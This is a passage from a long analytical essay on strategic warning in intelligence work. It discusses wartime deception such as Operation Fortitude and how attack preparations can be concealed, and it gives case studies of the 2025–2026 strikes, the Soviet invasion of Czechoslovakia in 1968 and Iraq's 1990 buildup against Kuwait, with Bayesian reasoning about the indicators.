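Some of the false evidence took a large military effort to produce. Farquhar reports that the air part of the plan took almost half of the Allied bombing effort in the four months before the landing, and that the Pas-de-Calais received about four times as much bombing as Normandy. Much of this was useful anyway, because wrecked bridges and rail yards also kept German reserves from moving west. A deception is easier to justify when the false signal also has a practical use. The part of Fortitude that threatened Norway used fewer than 500 men. It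 could be so small because German aircraft did not reach Scotland to check.

The Germans still believed the fiction after the landing on 6 June. A double agent whom the British called Garbo reported that Patton's army group, with 11 divisions, was still waiting to attack the Pas-de-Calais, and the German high command refused to release the armoured reserve there. It is hard to say how much Fortitude contributed, because the Germans had already judged the Pas-de-Calais the likeliest place for sound military reasons. Rein cites the "Magruder Principle", which holds that strengthening an existing belief is easier than creating a new one. Egypt also exploited an existing belief in 1973, when it planted stories about its army's poor maintenance, knowing that Israel already thought the army unready.

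An attacker has less use for such tricks before a war starts. Grabo pointed out that conspicuous false preparations would only make the victim suspicious if he did not yet expect an attack. In peacetime, faking an invasion mainly suits a state that is bluffing, and it may take fewer resources than analysts assume. By the earlier estimate, about 48 donations a day would keep 2,000 units of fresh red cells beside a division. A government that knew foreigners were watching for blood supplies could keep that up for weeks to make a threat convincing.

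### What hiding each indicator would cost

The entries in this table are judgments, and they assume a ground attack.

| Indicator | How an attacker could hide it | Cost to the attacker | What may still show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live ammunition | Keep it in rear depots until the last days | Units may run short early | Trains, emptied depots, requisitioned trucks |
| Blood | Use frozen cells, or deliver it on the last day | More of the badly wounded die | Blood drives, shortages in civilian hospitals |
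| Bridging equipment | Leave it behind after a drill | Low | Convoys going home empty, units elsewhere without bridges |
| Families | Leave them in place | Exposure to retaliation, worried soldiers | Well-informed families leaving on their own |
| Leave and discharges | Continue them until the last day | Units below strength | Sudden recalls, crowded trains, absent employees |
| A month's supplies | Build them up over many months, or plan a short war | High expense, or an advance that stalls | Delayed freight, fuel shortages |
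| Wartime headquarters | Use couriers and brief commanders late | Slow orders, confusion | Unusual radio silence, missing generals |

The less a leader minds losing soldiers, the more readily he can hide preparations for an attack by leaving blood supplies behind. In the earlier estimate for an armoured division, about 50 wounded men would need large transfusions in two weeks of fighting. Without the blood, most of them might die, but a division of 18,000 would lose hardly any fighting strength, whereas a lack of ammunition would stop it altogether. A lack of blood at the front is therefore only weak evidence that a leader who cares little about his soldiers' lives isn't planning to attack.

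The side effects of preparations are harder to control than the preparations because they involve people who do not know about the planned attack. A haulier whose trucks the army has taken tells his customers why their goods are late. Soldiers carry phones that connect to local masts, and they and their relatives post pictures. An army can confiscate the phones, but it also departs from the baseline if every phone in a garrison stops connecting on the same day.

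### Attacks that need few of the classic preparations

In the early hours of 13 June 2025, Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites, missile forces and senior commanders. The two countries share no border, and Israel was not sending an army, so it did not need bridges, field hospitals or a month's supplies near a front. Its aircraft flew from their usual bases, which hold fuel and bombs at all times. Israeli agents had smuggled drones into Iran beforehand. Iran and the United States were due to hold nuclear talks on 15 June, and Iranian officials reportedly expected Israel not to attack before then.

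The clearest public sign came from Israel's ally, the United States, which on 11 June ordered non-essential staff to leave its embassy in Baghdad and let military dependents leave bases across the region. Israel could control its own military leave and announcements, but it could not easily stop Washington from protecting American families. Moscow's evacuation of Soviet families before the 1973 war was a similar sign from a friendly government. An Iranian analyst still could not have been sure what the American departures meant, because Washington might have taken the same steps to put pressure on Iran before the talks, or out of fear that the talks would fail.

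The United States joined the attack on Iran on 22 June. The talks had been cancelled two days after the Israeli attack began, and on 19 June the White House said that President Trump would decide within two weeks whether to strike. Some of the bombers flew west over the Pacific as decoys, and amateur flight trackers followed them while the others flew east to Iran.

Two American operations in 2026 followed much more visible buildups. US warships had gathered in the Caribbean since August 2025, officially to stop drug smuggling, before American forces raided Caracas on 3 January and captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. On 28 February the United States and Israel jointly attacked Iran, after weeks of American reinforcement and two days after another round of talks. In both cases outsiders could see the forces but could not tell whether Washington had decided to use them or still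 hoped that the threat would be enough.

Analysts need a different list of indicators for strikes and raids, including tanker aircraft moving forward, ships leaving port at short notice, extra air defences and allies withdrawing their people. These signs may appear only days or hours ahead, and all of them are also consistent with a buildup meant only to coerce.

### Independent sources, unwatched items and deception as evidence

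Barton Whaley, whose study of military deception Grabo relied on, concluded that deceivers almost always succeed, even against victims skilled in deception. That may overstate their success, because deceptions that failed, or that nobody noticed, are less likely to enter the historical record. But Grabo agreed that even simple tricks had often worked, and advised analysts to expect deception whenever a state was mobilizing for something important.

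Independent sources are the best protection, provided that no single deceiver could control them all. Suppose a German analyst has two sources. Each names Calais nine times in ten if the landing will be there, and one time in ten if it won't. If the sources are independent and both name Calais, the likelihood ratio is 9 × 9, or 81. Now suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the enemy controls both and would have them name Calais if, and only if, the landing will be elsewhere. The probability that both name Calais is then 0.9 × 0.81, or 0.729, if the landing will be there, and 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1, or 0.109, if it won't. The ratio falls to about 7, and adding more sources that the same enemy might control could never raise it to 9. A photograph showing empty fields where Patton's divisions were supposed to be would therefore have helped the analyst more than another spy's report.

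It also helps to watch things the attacker does not know are being watched. Egypt staged its pilgrimage messages because it knew Israel was listening, but it probably could not have staged every freight timetable and hospital order in the country. The advantage does not last, because attackers learn which items gave them away, as Japan did near Formosa.

Deception can itself be evidence. If a government speaks gently while its forces grow, or announces a withdrawal that did not take place, as Russia did near Ukraine in February 2022, it presumably has something to hide. Grabo thought recognizing this was a large part of the task. But some states lie out of habit, and governments that are only bluffing lie too. Moscow's troop figures for its exercises have sometimes been far below outside estimates, so a false figure from Moscow is weaker evidence than one from a government that usually reports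 accurately.

Some false reports come from people other than the attacker. Before China intervened in Korea in 1950, many contradictory reports confused American analysts. Grabo thought most of them probably came from people in the Far East who made up intelligence to sell, rather than from the Chinese government. She recommended setting aside the doubtful material, keeping a short list of facts from reliable sources, and concentrating on what the military forces were doing. That works better for a large army assembling on a border than for an air force that can attack from its home bases.

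Cancian (2018), in *This Isn't the Surprise You Were Expecting*, argues that better intelligence helps but some surprise is inevitable. His research project changed its name from "avoiding surprise" to "coping with surprise". Grabo likewise thought the best defence against deception might be to keep one's own forces ready, so that a government could misjudge the enemy's intentions without losing its fleet.

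### When no evidence could refute the theory

An analyst who has learned to suspect deception can treat even a lack of visible preparations as evidence of a coming attack, by assuming that the enemy is hiding them. In February 1942, two months after Pearl Harbor, General John DeWitt, who commanded the US Army on the West Coast, argued that the absence of sabotage by Japanese Americans was a confirming sign that sabotage would come. The government went on to remove about 120,000 people from their homes.

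Probability theory rules this reasoning out. If seeing something would raise the probability of attack, then failing to see it must lower that probability, at least a little. In the earlier example, blood stocks accompany 80 per cent of attacks and 4 per cent of exercises. Suppose that attackers hide the blood nine times in ten, so that analysts see it before only 8 per cent of attacks, while an army on exercise hides nothing. Not seeing blood then lowers the probability of attack from about 7.7 to 7.4 per cent, so even with good concealment, its absence is still evidence against an attack, though very weak evidence.

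Silence can count as a warning only where there is normally noise. If a fleet that usually transmits every day stops, the silence departs from its baseline and may well be more common before an attack than at other times. DeWitt had no such baseline, because an absence of sabotage is also normal among people who are not planning any.

An analyst who suspects hidden preparations should therefore write down in advance what the attacker would have to give up to hide them, which side effects the concealment would leave, and by what date she should have seen them. If that date arrives and she has good coverage, but freight is running on time and the hauliers still have their trucks, she has to lower her estimate of how likely hidden preparations are.

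## Czechoslovakia, 1968: an invasion announced as exercises

In late July 1968 the Soviet army took trucks and their drivers from civilian work at the height of the harvest, and Moscow announced an exercise for its supply services. Four weeks later Soviet forces invaded Czechoslovakia. American analysts had seen the buildup and many of its unusual features, but most expected Moscow not to invade.

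Czechoslovakia belonged to the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led military alliance. In January 1968 Alexander Dubček became leader of the country's ruling Communist Party. He allowed freer speech and planned real elections, while promising to keep the country in the alliance. Soviet leaders worried that the party would lose control and that the reforms would spread to neighbouring countries.

### The buildup by date

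Most of these dates come from *Strategic Warning and The Role of Intelligence*, a CIA booklet on declassified records, produced with President Lyndon Johnson's library. Grabo is the source for the August movements into Poland.

| Date | Military activity | Public and political events |
|---|---|---|
| 8–10 May | Soviet troops move towards the Czechoslovak border | Pact leaders meet in Moscow without Dubček |
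| 31 May–30 June | Pact troops enter Czechoslovakia | The alliance holds a command exercise there from 20 June |
| From 23 July | The Soviet army mobilizes reservists and civilian trucks | Moscow announces a "rear services exercise" in the western Soviet Union |
| 29–31 July | More Soviet troops enter Poland and East Germany | Moscow extends the exercise to both countries; Soviet and Czechoslovak leaders hold talks at Čierna nad Tisou |
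| 1–3 August | Most of the invasion force is in place; the last troops from the June exercise leave Czechoslovakia | The talks end in an understanding, and Pact leaders issue a joint statement at Bratislava |
| 7–10 August | Supply movements continue and further divisions enter Poland | Most Soviet leaders go on holiday; Moscow announces the end of the supply exercise |
| 11–20 August | The invasion force stays in place | Moscow holds an air defence exercise |
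| Night of 20–21 August | The invasion begins | Soviet leaders have returned early for an emergency meeting |

In May the Soviet army called up reservists to fill out the units it sent to the border. US intelligence missed the call-up, according to Grabo. Also in May, one regiment reportedly received ammunition and then had to hand it back. If that is right, someone was preparing for an order that did not come, but a single report about one regiment is weak evidence. The CIA counted 39 Soviet divisions available for an intervention, but concluded on 9 May that Moscow was making a show of force to slow the reforms.

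The June exercise gave Soviet troops a reason to enter the country, and some were slow to leave. On 23 July Czechoslovak officers said that 5,000 to 6,000 remained. By the end of the month most had left but were just across the border, and the road signs for their convoys were still standing.

Soviet special forces landed at Prague airport late on 20 August. About 250,000 troops in 20 divisions then crossed the border from the north, east and south, and ten more Soviet divisions filled the positions those troops had left.

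### What an exercise did not explain

Some of these facts are consistent with an exercise, since armies rehearse supply and move divisions across allied countries. It is much harder to explain why a planner who could choose the dates would take trucks and drivers from civilian work during the harvest, when farms needed them most. Railway wagons also ran short in the last week of July.

The supply units are even harder to explain as part of an exercise. The Soviet army had to mobilize reserve transport units, which ferried stocks from the Soviet Union to forward bases. If this had been an exercise, they could have gone home when it officially ended on 10 August. Instead, they kept ferrying supplies after the invasion, and the army released them only in the autumn, when it withdrew much of the invasion force. There were still signs of shortages, even though the Czechoslovak army did not fight.

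According to Grabo, the alerts and deployments also completely disrupted the Soviet army's summer training programme, and the forces involved held no real exercises all summer. The second claim may be too sweeping, because the CIA booklet lists the June command exercise and the August air defence exercise as events that took place, though it also describes the whole series as a mask for the buildup.

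Grabo complained that many intelligence reports repeated the Soviet descriptions of these exercises as if they were true. Some reviews written after the invasion still did so and included the scenarios from the Soviet press.

She thought analysts could, with some difficulty, have explained the divisions around Czechoslovakia as pressure on Dubček, since a tank division on the border is frightening whether or not it has supplies for a campaign. But she saw "no conceivable need" for the supply buildup "except for an actual invasion", and wrote that it was perhaps the most decisive evidence for the analysts who expected one.

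That is a convincing argument against an exercise, but it overstates the case against coercion, because Moscow would have needed the same trucks if it had been trying to coerce Czechoslovakia and was prepared to fight. Moscow also announced much of the July mobilization, which is how US intelligence recognized it, and announcing a mobilization is a good way to frighten a neighbour.

The events of August are better evidence that the Soviet Union was not merely applying pressure. For the first two weeks of the month the Soviet press stopped attacking Czechoslovakia, but more divisions kept entering Poland. A government that only wants to frighten its neighbour has little reason to add forces quietly while it softens its public tone, though it might still do so as insurance in case the neighbour breaks the agreement.

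### The quiet of early August

US intelligence was most alert to an invasion at the beginning of August, when most of the combat divisions had arrived. The CIA's Office of Strategic Research warned that the Soviet high command had completed enough preparations to intervene "if that is deemed necessary by the political leadership".

Then the talks at Čierna ended in an understanding. The Soviet news agency described their atmosphere as one of "frankness and comradeship", which CIA analysts took as code for tough talk but no action. On 4 August the American embassy in Prague credited Dubček's government with "saving its skin at Cierna", in the State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in Czechoslovakia to the Department of State* (1968). The US ambassador to Moscow left for a holiday in Venice that the earlier tension had delayed, according to Time's *The Limits of Intelligence*.

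Grabo described a letdown in which assessments almost immediately emphasized the Soviet capability to invade less. In her view, analysts had judged the army's readiness by its most visible part, the combat divisions. These were in place by 1 August, but supplies were still moving until at least 10 August, and the commanders probably felt less ready than the Americans thought they were. The army may therefore have needed some of the delay to finish preparing.

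The Soviet force was also larger than it looked. Most of the first news of troops entering Poland came from tourists and other travellers, who made about half a dozen reports of heavy movements at the border crossings within two or three days. Western observers then found two assembly areas, one north and one south of Warsaw, but could not get into them. As with the Chinese buildup in 1950, the official record left out units that the specialists could not identify. The Soviets turned out to have 11 or 12 divisions in Poland instead of the usual two, more than even the most worried analysts would have accepted in early August.

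After the two governments reached an agreement, it was reasonable to lower the estimated probability of an invasion in the next few days. But the agreement could collapse within a week, so it was unwise to relax while the invasion force was still growing.

Little arrived in the last days to correct the mistake. The CIA had no new satellite photographs in the three weeks before the invasion because the satellite in orbit did not return its film until afterwards. The film showed airfields packed with aircraft, and Soviet vehicles marked with white crosses to distinguish them from identical Czechoslovak ones. Soviet forces across central Europe also imposed a communications blackout around 18 August. Grabo wrote that most of the final indications reached Washington too late to help.

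### Two views of Soviet aims

In a study written after the invasion, Grabo described two groups of American analysts who had disagreed since at least mid-July, before the main mobilization began. One group doubted that the Soviet Union could reverse the changes in Czechoslovakia, even by force. These analysts thought that the Soviet Union had matured since it crushed the Hungarian revolt in 1956, and that an invasion would damage its reputation, its relations with Western communist parties and its improving relations with the United States. Because they considered an invasion somewhat irrational, they tended to see each new troop movement as more pressure.

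The other group thought that Soviet leaders considered an invasion a lesser evil than losing Czechoslovakia and would use any means, including force, to keep control of it. These analysts interpreted the same movements as preparations for an invasion.

The Czechoslovak army's military importance could support either view. In a war with NATO, it would have led the Warsaw Pact's attack into southern Germany. The second group believed this made the country too important for Moscow to lose. In the spring, however, CIA analysts reasoned that a premature intervention would demoralize an army the Soviet Union needed, so Soviet leaders would probably wait and hope for the best. As late as April, the analysts also took continued Soviet deliveries of petrol, flour and iron ore to Czechoslovakia as a sign that Moscow was tolerating the reforms.

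Two analysts who agreed about the supply buildup could still have given the president opposite advice if they started with different estimates of the chance of invasion. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the buildup was five times as likely before an invasion as during a campaign of pressure. By Bayes' rule, an analyst who had put the chance of invasion at 2 per cent would raise it to about 9 per cent, while one who had started at 40 per cent would raise it to about 77 per cent.

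Grabo thought the effect went further, because an analyst's view of what is rational also influences which reports he passes on. Frank Denny, who directed the National Indications Center, where she worked, had argued in the early 1960s that analysts will not accept an activity as preparation for attack unless they already think an attack is at least possible.

Grabo concluded from cases like this that warning "has failed more often for lack of political perception" than for lack of military evidence. In another of her examples, US Army intelligence was correctly reporting by March 1950 that North Korea could attack at any time, but added that it did not expect an attack for the time being.

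President Johnson's reaction on 20 August also fits her argument. That morning Richard Helms, the director of the CIA, learned that Soviet leaders had interrupted their holidays for an urgent meeting. He and his senior analysts took this and the military alert as signs that an invasion was probably coming. Johnson told him, "Dick, that Moscow meeting is to talk about us." Helms did not know that the American and Soviet governments were due to announce talks on limiting nuclear weapons the next day. Johnson's explanation for the meeting was reasonable, but it did not account for the military divisions around Czechoslovakia.

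Her conclusion is harder to support as a general rule, because she wrote "more often" without giving a count. Some of her own cases count against it, such as the undetected departure of Soviet troops for Cuba in 1962. It is also easy to say after the invasion who perceived Soviet aims correctly. In 1969 some American officers expected a Soviet attack on China that never came, so people who were willing to believe the worst of Moscow were not always right.

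### Grabo's account and the records

Grabo's account is not neutral, because she worked on warning throughout the crisis and later defended the methods of the analysts who had taken the buildup most seriously. In her book she answered yes to all five of her questions about whether an attack made sense for the Soviet Union in 1968, but by then she knew that it had invaded.

The declassified records support much of her account. According to the CIA booklet, analysts considered the supply exercise the most ominous of the series because it involved reservists, civilian transport and forces from Latvia to Ukraine. The booklet also confirms that most analysts still expected restraint, and that fear of an invasion declined across the Johnson administration after the Bratislava meeting.

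The White House was also following the troop movements. Walt Rostow, the national security adviser, mentioned them to President Johnson on 23 July in the *Czech Situation Report Sent from Rostow to President Johnson* (1968). He expressed no surprise in his *Memo from Rostow to President Johnson regarding the Czech invasion* (1968), written on the day of the invasion. Two days later, with the *Memo Regarding Intelligence and Czech Crisis* (1968), he sent Johnson two press stories meant to counter reports of an intelligence failure. These two memos are weak evidence that the White House expected the invasion, because an adviser has good reason not to look surprised afterwards.

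Unlike Grabo, the CIA historian Donald Steury maintains in the booklet's main essay that "ample, precise, and accurate" strategic warning arrived all summer and that the agencies never withdrew it. CIA officials likewise wrote in a draft review dated 22 November 1968 that the intelligence agencies had recognized a possible crisis from its beginning in January (CIA, 1968).

But the warnings the booklet quotes mostly describe what the Soviet Union could do. The Office of Strategic Research's statement from early August is an example of the wording Grabo disliked. Radio Prague's *CIA clearly warned of Warsaw Pact invasion in 1968* made the statement sound like a forecast by reporting that the CIA had said an invasion could happen two weeks later. In the original statement, two weeks is the time the Soviet command had taken to complete its preparations.

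Grabo used "strategic warning" to mean a forecast that an attack is probable. By that definition, she seems to be right that the agencies put off making that judgment while they waited for clearer evidence. The Pike Committee, which investigated the intelligence agencies for the House of Representatives in the 1970s, titled its section on the invasion "Failure of tactical warning". Grabo would have thought this the wrong criticism, because she believed the agencies already had enough evidence and relied too much on a last-minute alert.

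*From Spring Part Two*, a declassified history by the National Security Agency, answers "yes and no" to the question of whether there was an intelligence failure. It repeats one scholar's view that the Defense Intelligence Agency would almost certainly have issued a warning in 1968 if it had already had the warning system it developed later. If that is right, the agencies' weakness was in judging their evidence more than in collecting it.

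The records give less support to her claim that the supply buildup had no conceivable purpose but an invasion. Just after the invasion, CIA analysts concluded that Soviet leaders had decided very late, some time after the Bratislava meeting. They suspected that a fragile balance in the leadership had tipped in favour of those who had wanted force all along. The historian Kieran Williams (1998), in *Nové zdroje o sovietskom rozhodovacom procese v priebehu československej krízy 1968*, used newly available archives to argue against the theory of a split leadership. He found that the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, was relatively united and decided to invade because it was convinced that Dubček and his colleagues were deceiving it.

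Williams's account fits the second group's view that Soviet leaders were serious about Czechoslovakia. So does a retrospective study in which CIA analysts called the leaders fallible in tactics but certain in their objectives (CIA, 1970). But if the leaders invaded because they thought Dubček had broken his word, they may not yet have decided to use force when they mobilized the trucks in July. The preparations would then have been real but conditional, like the American ones against Cuba in 1962.

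In that case no analyst could have discovered a final decision in early August, because the Soviet leadership had not yet made one. An accurate warning would have been that the Soviet Union would probably invade unless Dubček gave it what it wanted. The CIA's Office of National Estimates came close to this on 17 July, when it wrote that an intervention would remain possible for some time and that suitable concessions would remove the need for one. It did not say how likely either outcome was.

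## Iraq, July 1990: coercion or invasion

Iraqi tanks gathered near Kuwait in July 1990, just after Iraq had threatened it in public. Most American officials assumed that the tanks were part of the threat, and hardly anyone in Washington took them for an exercise. Officials disagreed about whether Iraq's president, Saddam Hussein, would use the tanks.

Iraq ended its eight-year war with Iran in 1988 owing about $80 billion. Its government accused Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates of pumping more oil than their OPEC quotas allowed, which kept the price down. On 16 July 1990 the foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, sent the Arab League a letter that also accused Kuwait of stealing oil from the Rumaila field on the border and putting police posts and farms on Iraqi land. Saddam said in a speech published the next day that if words failed, Iraq would have to take "effective action to put things right".

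### The buildup and the judgments

*A Chronology of Defense Intelligence in the Gulf War* (Shellum, 1997) records what the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service, saw and wrote each day. US Central Command, which ran American operations in the Middle East, had declared WATCHCON IV for Iraq on 24 April. WATCHCON IV is the lowest of the four levels of concern and means a potential threat.

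| Date | Iraqi activity | American judgments |
|---|---|---|
| 19 July | First reports of two divisions moving towards the border | DIA's senior officer for the Middle East: "not a rehearsal" |
| 20 July | Tank and artillery battalions 30 miles north of Kuwait | DIA digest: significant force unlikely, small incursions possible |
| 21 July | Parts of two more armoured divisions arrive, without logistics units | WATCHCON III (increased threat) |
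| 22 July | More than 3,000 military vehicles head south from Baghdad; 305 tanks and 198 guns near the border | DIA forms a working group |
| 23 July | More artillery and the first anti-aircraft missiles arrive; work starts on a logistics site | |
| 24–25 July | The force reaches roughly the size of an army corps | WATCHCON II (significant threat); DIA: Iraq could take all of Kuwait in five days but is unlikely to use force |
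| 27 July | The Republican Guard's supply train moves south | DIA digest: tension is subsiding |
| 30–31 July | The force stays in place | DIA digest: some military action likely if Kuwait stands firm |
| 1 August | Artillery reaches forward assembly areas | WATCHCON I (clear and immediate threat): invasion imminent |
| 2 August | Iraq invades | |

Walter Lang, DIA's senior Middle East officer, disagreed with the agency's publications for most of this time. His message of 19 July went to the agency's director and on to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. On 27 July, the digest described the tension as subsiding and speculated that Kuwait would give Saddam most of what he wanted. The same day, Lang and his colleagues told the Kuwaiti ambassador "unequivocally" that Iraq was going to invade. Lang wrote again on 30 and 31 July that Saddam was not bluffing. DIA (2015), an official history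 of the agency's work in the 1990s, describes the meeting but omits that day's digest.

The WATCHCON level measures concern about a threat to American citizens, interests and forces, not the probability of an attack, so it did not settle the disagreement. On 25 July, DIA could therefore both raise the level to II and publish an assessment that force was unlikely. The level stayed at II for a week while the supplies moved south. On 1 August it rose to I, the first time that any American command or agency had declared that level before a conflict.

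DIA treated an Iraqi invasion of Kuwait as something to plan for but did not think it likely. It had circulated a scenario for an invasion, and Central Command's staff spent 20 to 28 July on a command exercise based on it. But in November 1989 DIA analysts had written that Iraq was unlikely to attack Kuwait, because it wanted to protect its image of moderation.

Unlike the Americans, Britain's defence intelligence staff had no formal indicator system for Iraq or Kuwait. *Between Franks and Butler*, a study of two declassified British reviews, describes how attachés from the Baghdad embassy observed the Iraqi troops on 20–22 July and recorded the insignia of 17 brigades. From these, London confirmed that all eight divisions of the Republican Guard, Iraq's best troops, had joined the troop movement. The main British assessment committee then judged that it could not rule out military action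 in the "medium term". The invasion surprised both the British and American governments. Sir David Parry-Evans, who wrote one of the reviews, doubted that an indicator system would have told Britain any more, but thought it might have made the assessment more credible. American experience only weakly supports that view, since few senior American officials believed their own system's warnings.

### Charles Allen's warnings

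Charles Allen, a CIA veteran of 32 years, was the National Intelligence Officer for Warning, responsible for alerting the government to coming crises. On 21 July a colleague told him that Republican Guard troops had reached Basra, the Iraqi city nearest Kuwait. He then received a report from the British military attaché, who had counted about 3,000 vehicles hurrying war supplies south. Some of the vehicles belonged to civilian ministries. Allen reasoned, as Grabo had about Czechoslovakia, that a government short of money would not disrupt its own economy just to bluff.

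The 3,000 vehicles the attaché reported may well be the same traffic as the 3,000 in DIA's report of 22 July, and possibly the same sighting, so the two should probably count as one report.

Allen issued a "warning of war" on 25 July, putting the chance of an Iraqi attack at 60 per cent. The next day he took a specialist in satellite photographs to brief Richard Haass, the senior Middle East official on the National Security Council staff, but left thinking he had not persuaded Haass. On the morning of 1 August new photographs showed that Iraq had moved tanks and artillery close to the border overnight and flown ground-attack aircraft to southern airfields. Allen issued a "warning of attack" with a probability of at least 70 per cent. He delivered it to the White House himself and told Haass that Iraq would attack by the end of the day.

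The increase from 60 to 70 per cent seems too small for the evidence. It raises the odds from 1.5 to 1 to 2.33 to 1, which implies a likelihood ratio of only about 1.6 for the overnight movements. If Allen thought an attack was hours away, he must have considered those movements much stronger evidence than that. "At least" allowed for a higher figure, but an official who read only the number would have concluded that the danger had grown slightly.

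His earlier warnings may not have helped him. In February and March 1990 he had told the White House that a Soviet military crackdown in Lithuania was imminent, but none came that spring. Soviet troops attacked in Vilnius the following January, too late for the warning to be of use.

Allen relied mainly on what the army was doing. He recalled in an interview with Mitzel, reported in *When Will We Listen?* (1997), that the force was much larger than Iraq needed to seize the Kuwaiti part of the Rumaila field, and that Saddam's speeches had not been central to his judgment. Mitzel, a US Air Force officer, argued that the speeches should have been central. After reading translations of Iraqi speeches and newspapers, he concluded that by 17 July analysts should have considered an invasion nearly certain.

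Mitzel's claim goes too far. In April 1990 Saddam threatened to "make fire eat up half of Israel" if it attacked Iraq, and he had been accusing other Arab governments of weakness for months. A leader who wants a concession has as much reason to make violent threats as one who plans to invade. The speeches were therefore good evidence that Saddam was serious about the dispute, but poor evidence of how he would pursue it.

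### The case that Saddam was bluffing

The people who expected no invasion had good reasons. Saddam could get what he wanted without a war if Kuwait gave way. He wanted lower oil production, cancelled war debts, compensation and a better border, including two islands that would improve Iraq's access to the sea. The CIA's *National Intelligence Daily for Wednesday, 25 July 1990* (1990) explained why he was in a hurry. Low oil prices had cost Iraq more than $1 billion since January, inflation was running at 40 per cent, and foreign reserves would pay for only about three months of civilian imports.

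The threat seemed to be working. Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates agreed to reduce their output. A US Air Force chronology, published by the Department of Defense, gives $21 a barrel as the price under discussion on 27 July, and Mitzel reports that the Arab members of OPEC had agreed to a $2 increase. Kuwait and Iraq were due to hold talks in Jeddah, Saudi Arabia. If Iraq was getting what it wanted through threats, it had little reason to give its opponents a cause to fight.

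The size of Iraq's force was also consistent with a bluff, because Kuwait might have ignored a few battalions. The supplies that followed the tanks would likewise have made a threat more convincing.

Arab leaders repeatedly said that Saddam did not mean to attack. James Baker, the US secretary of state, recalled in his memoirs that King Hussein of Jordan and President Mubarak of Egypt said so as late as 31 July. He also wrote that most American allies had worried that spring and summer that Washington would overreact. The reassurances rested on a widespread belief that one Arab state would not invade another.

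Invading Kuwait was a bad way for Saddam to get what he wanted. Almost ten years later, Lawson's *Rethinking the Iraqi Invasion of Kuwait* called the attack puzzling because it was out of proportion to Iraq's complaints and an inefficient way to change Kuwait's policies. The CIA's analysts thought Saddam almost certainly feared that a large attack would bring in the United States. They were right that it would, and an American-led coalition drove his army out of Kuwait seven months after the invasion. But they wrongly assumed that he gave this danger as much weight as they did.

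This is a strong case, but the Arab assurances add much less to it than they seem to. The king and the president were largely repeating what Saddam had told them, so their statements amounted to a single report from Saddam, who had good reason to lie if he was planning an attack. Charles Powell, private secretary to the British prime minister Margaret Thatcher, later admitted that "we knew where every tank was, but we got his intentions wrong". He blamed the mistake on having believed what Saddam told other Arab leaders.

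According to a later CIA paper on warning, the agency said repeatedly in the year before the invasion that Iraq was unlikely to start a war soon, because it needed several years to recover from the war with Iran. The paper adds that analysts held this view so widely that they rarely examined it critically. Iraq's debts could equally well support the opposite conclusion, because a bankrupt government with a very large army and a rich neighbour has an obvious motive to seize that neighbour's wealth.

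Iraq's past behaviour was ambiguous as well. The CIA's daily noted that Iraq had threatened Kuwait with force in 1961 and 1973 and had failed both times because other countries resisted. That history was reassuring only if other countries would resist again. Britain had quickly sent troops to Kuwait in 1961, but in July 1990 no country had done so, and the CIA's analysts thought the mild reaction was probably encouraging Saddam.

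The word "bluff" also hid an important difference of opinion. Estvanik (1992), in *Intelligence and the Commander*, wrote that the CIA, DIA and State Department had all advised the president that Saddam was probably bluffing. But in its daily of 25 July, under the headline "Is Baghdad Bluffing?", the CIA wrote that he probably was not. CIA analysts expected a limited operation to put more pressure on Kuwait, but noted that the force could do whatever Saddam decided. They correctly judged that he was prepared to fight but underestimated how much of the country he would take.

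As in the earlier calculation, an analyst therefore needed at least three explanations for the tanks, in this case: a threat without fighting, the seizure of a border strip, and the conquest of the whole country. In its assessment of 25 July, DIA estimated that Iraq could take limited objectives in 48 hours and the whole country in five days. Allen's remark about the size of the force is evidence for conquest, but it is not conclusive, because an army that expects the enemy's allies to arrive may bring far more than its first objective requires.

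### The guns, the supplies and the time left

Supplies were the first sign that Iraq was preparing a serious operation rather than a low-effort display. On 21 July analysts had looked for logistics units and found none, but two days later Iraqi troops began to set up a logistics site. DIA assessed in its warning notice of 24 July that the force already had the supply arrangements it needed. The further supplies reported on 27 July, together with the trucks from civilian ministries, made it hard to believe that the threat was empty.

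As in Czechoslovakia, the indicators were less useful for telling an invasion from a serious threat. Eight divisions waiting in the desert in July need a lot of water and fuel whether or not they attack. Iraq also switched on its air defence radars on 29 July, which the Air Force chronology calls "a sign of impending battle". It may have been, but Iraq also had defensive reasons to switch them on, because it had just provoked an American exercise with the Emirates.

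Analysts could learn much more from the overnight movements before 1 August. Tanks in a rear assembly area can threaten Kuwait for weeks, but artillery has to be within range of its targets when an attack begins. Iraq moved its artillery, tanks and aircraft forward together, completing a deployment that was necessary for an attack but not for a threat. Saddam could still have been trying to frighten Kuwait's negotiators, who were then meeting the Iraqis in Jeddah, but this was much less likely than it had been a week before.

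This better evidence arrived very late. The invasion began in the early hours of 2 August in Kuwait, which was still the evening of 1 August in Washington, so Allen's last warning gave the White House less than half a day's notice. The first report of a logistics site had given about ten days. A 1979 Pentagon study estimated that the United States would need ten to twenty days to bring substantial ground forces to the Gulf. To send troops in time, officials would have had to act while coercion and invasion were both still plausible explanations.

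American officials could have taken smaller steps. Central Command's planners proposed speeding up an aircraft carrier already on its way, moving ships loaded with Marine equipment from the island of Diego Garcia, sending a squadron or so of fighters to Saudi Arabia, or putting bombers on Diego Garcia. They sent the list to the Joint Chiefs and heard nothing more. The administration did send two tanker aircraft to the Emirates for a small exercise and add a few ships in the Gulf. Colin Powell, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, later acknowledged that he had not been quick to take up the proposals.

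Estvanik saw a dilemma. If the United States did nothing decisive, Iraq could take Kuwait, but if Saddam was bluffing, a strong American response might look like imperial meddling and weaken Washington's influence in the region. That is a good objection to landing fighters in Saudi Arabia, which also required Saudi consent, but a much weaker one to hurrying a carrier across the open sea. A carrier alone might not have stopped Saddam, but sending it cost so little that, by the earlier comparison of cost with loss, even an official who put the chance of invasion at 10 per cent had a reason to do it.

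Kuwait did little to prepare, though it had the most to lose. Its army went on full alert on 17 July, but on 25 July the CIA's daily report noted that Kuwait did not seem to be making major preparations to stop an invasion. The next day the army partly stood down because the government was growing confident about the OPEC talks. Kuwait may also have hoped to calm Saddam.

Al-Monitor (2015) described more than 100,000 Iraqi troops near Kuwait by 25 July, although it compared the crisis to a summer storm that came with little or no warning. Washington learned of the buildup two weeks before the invasion, but had about half a day's notice that Iraq would attack.

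### When Saddam decided

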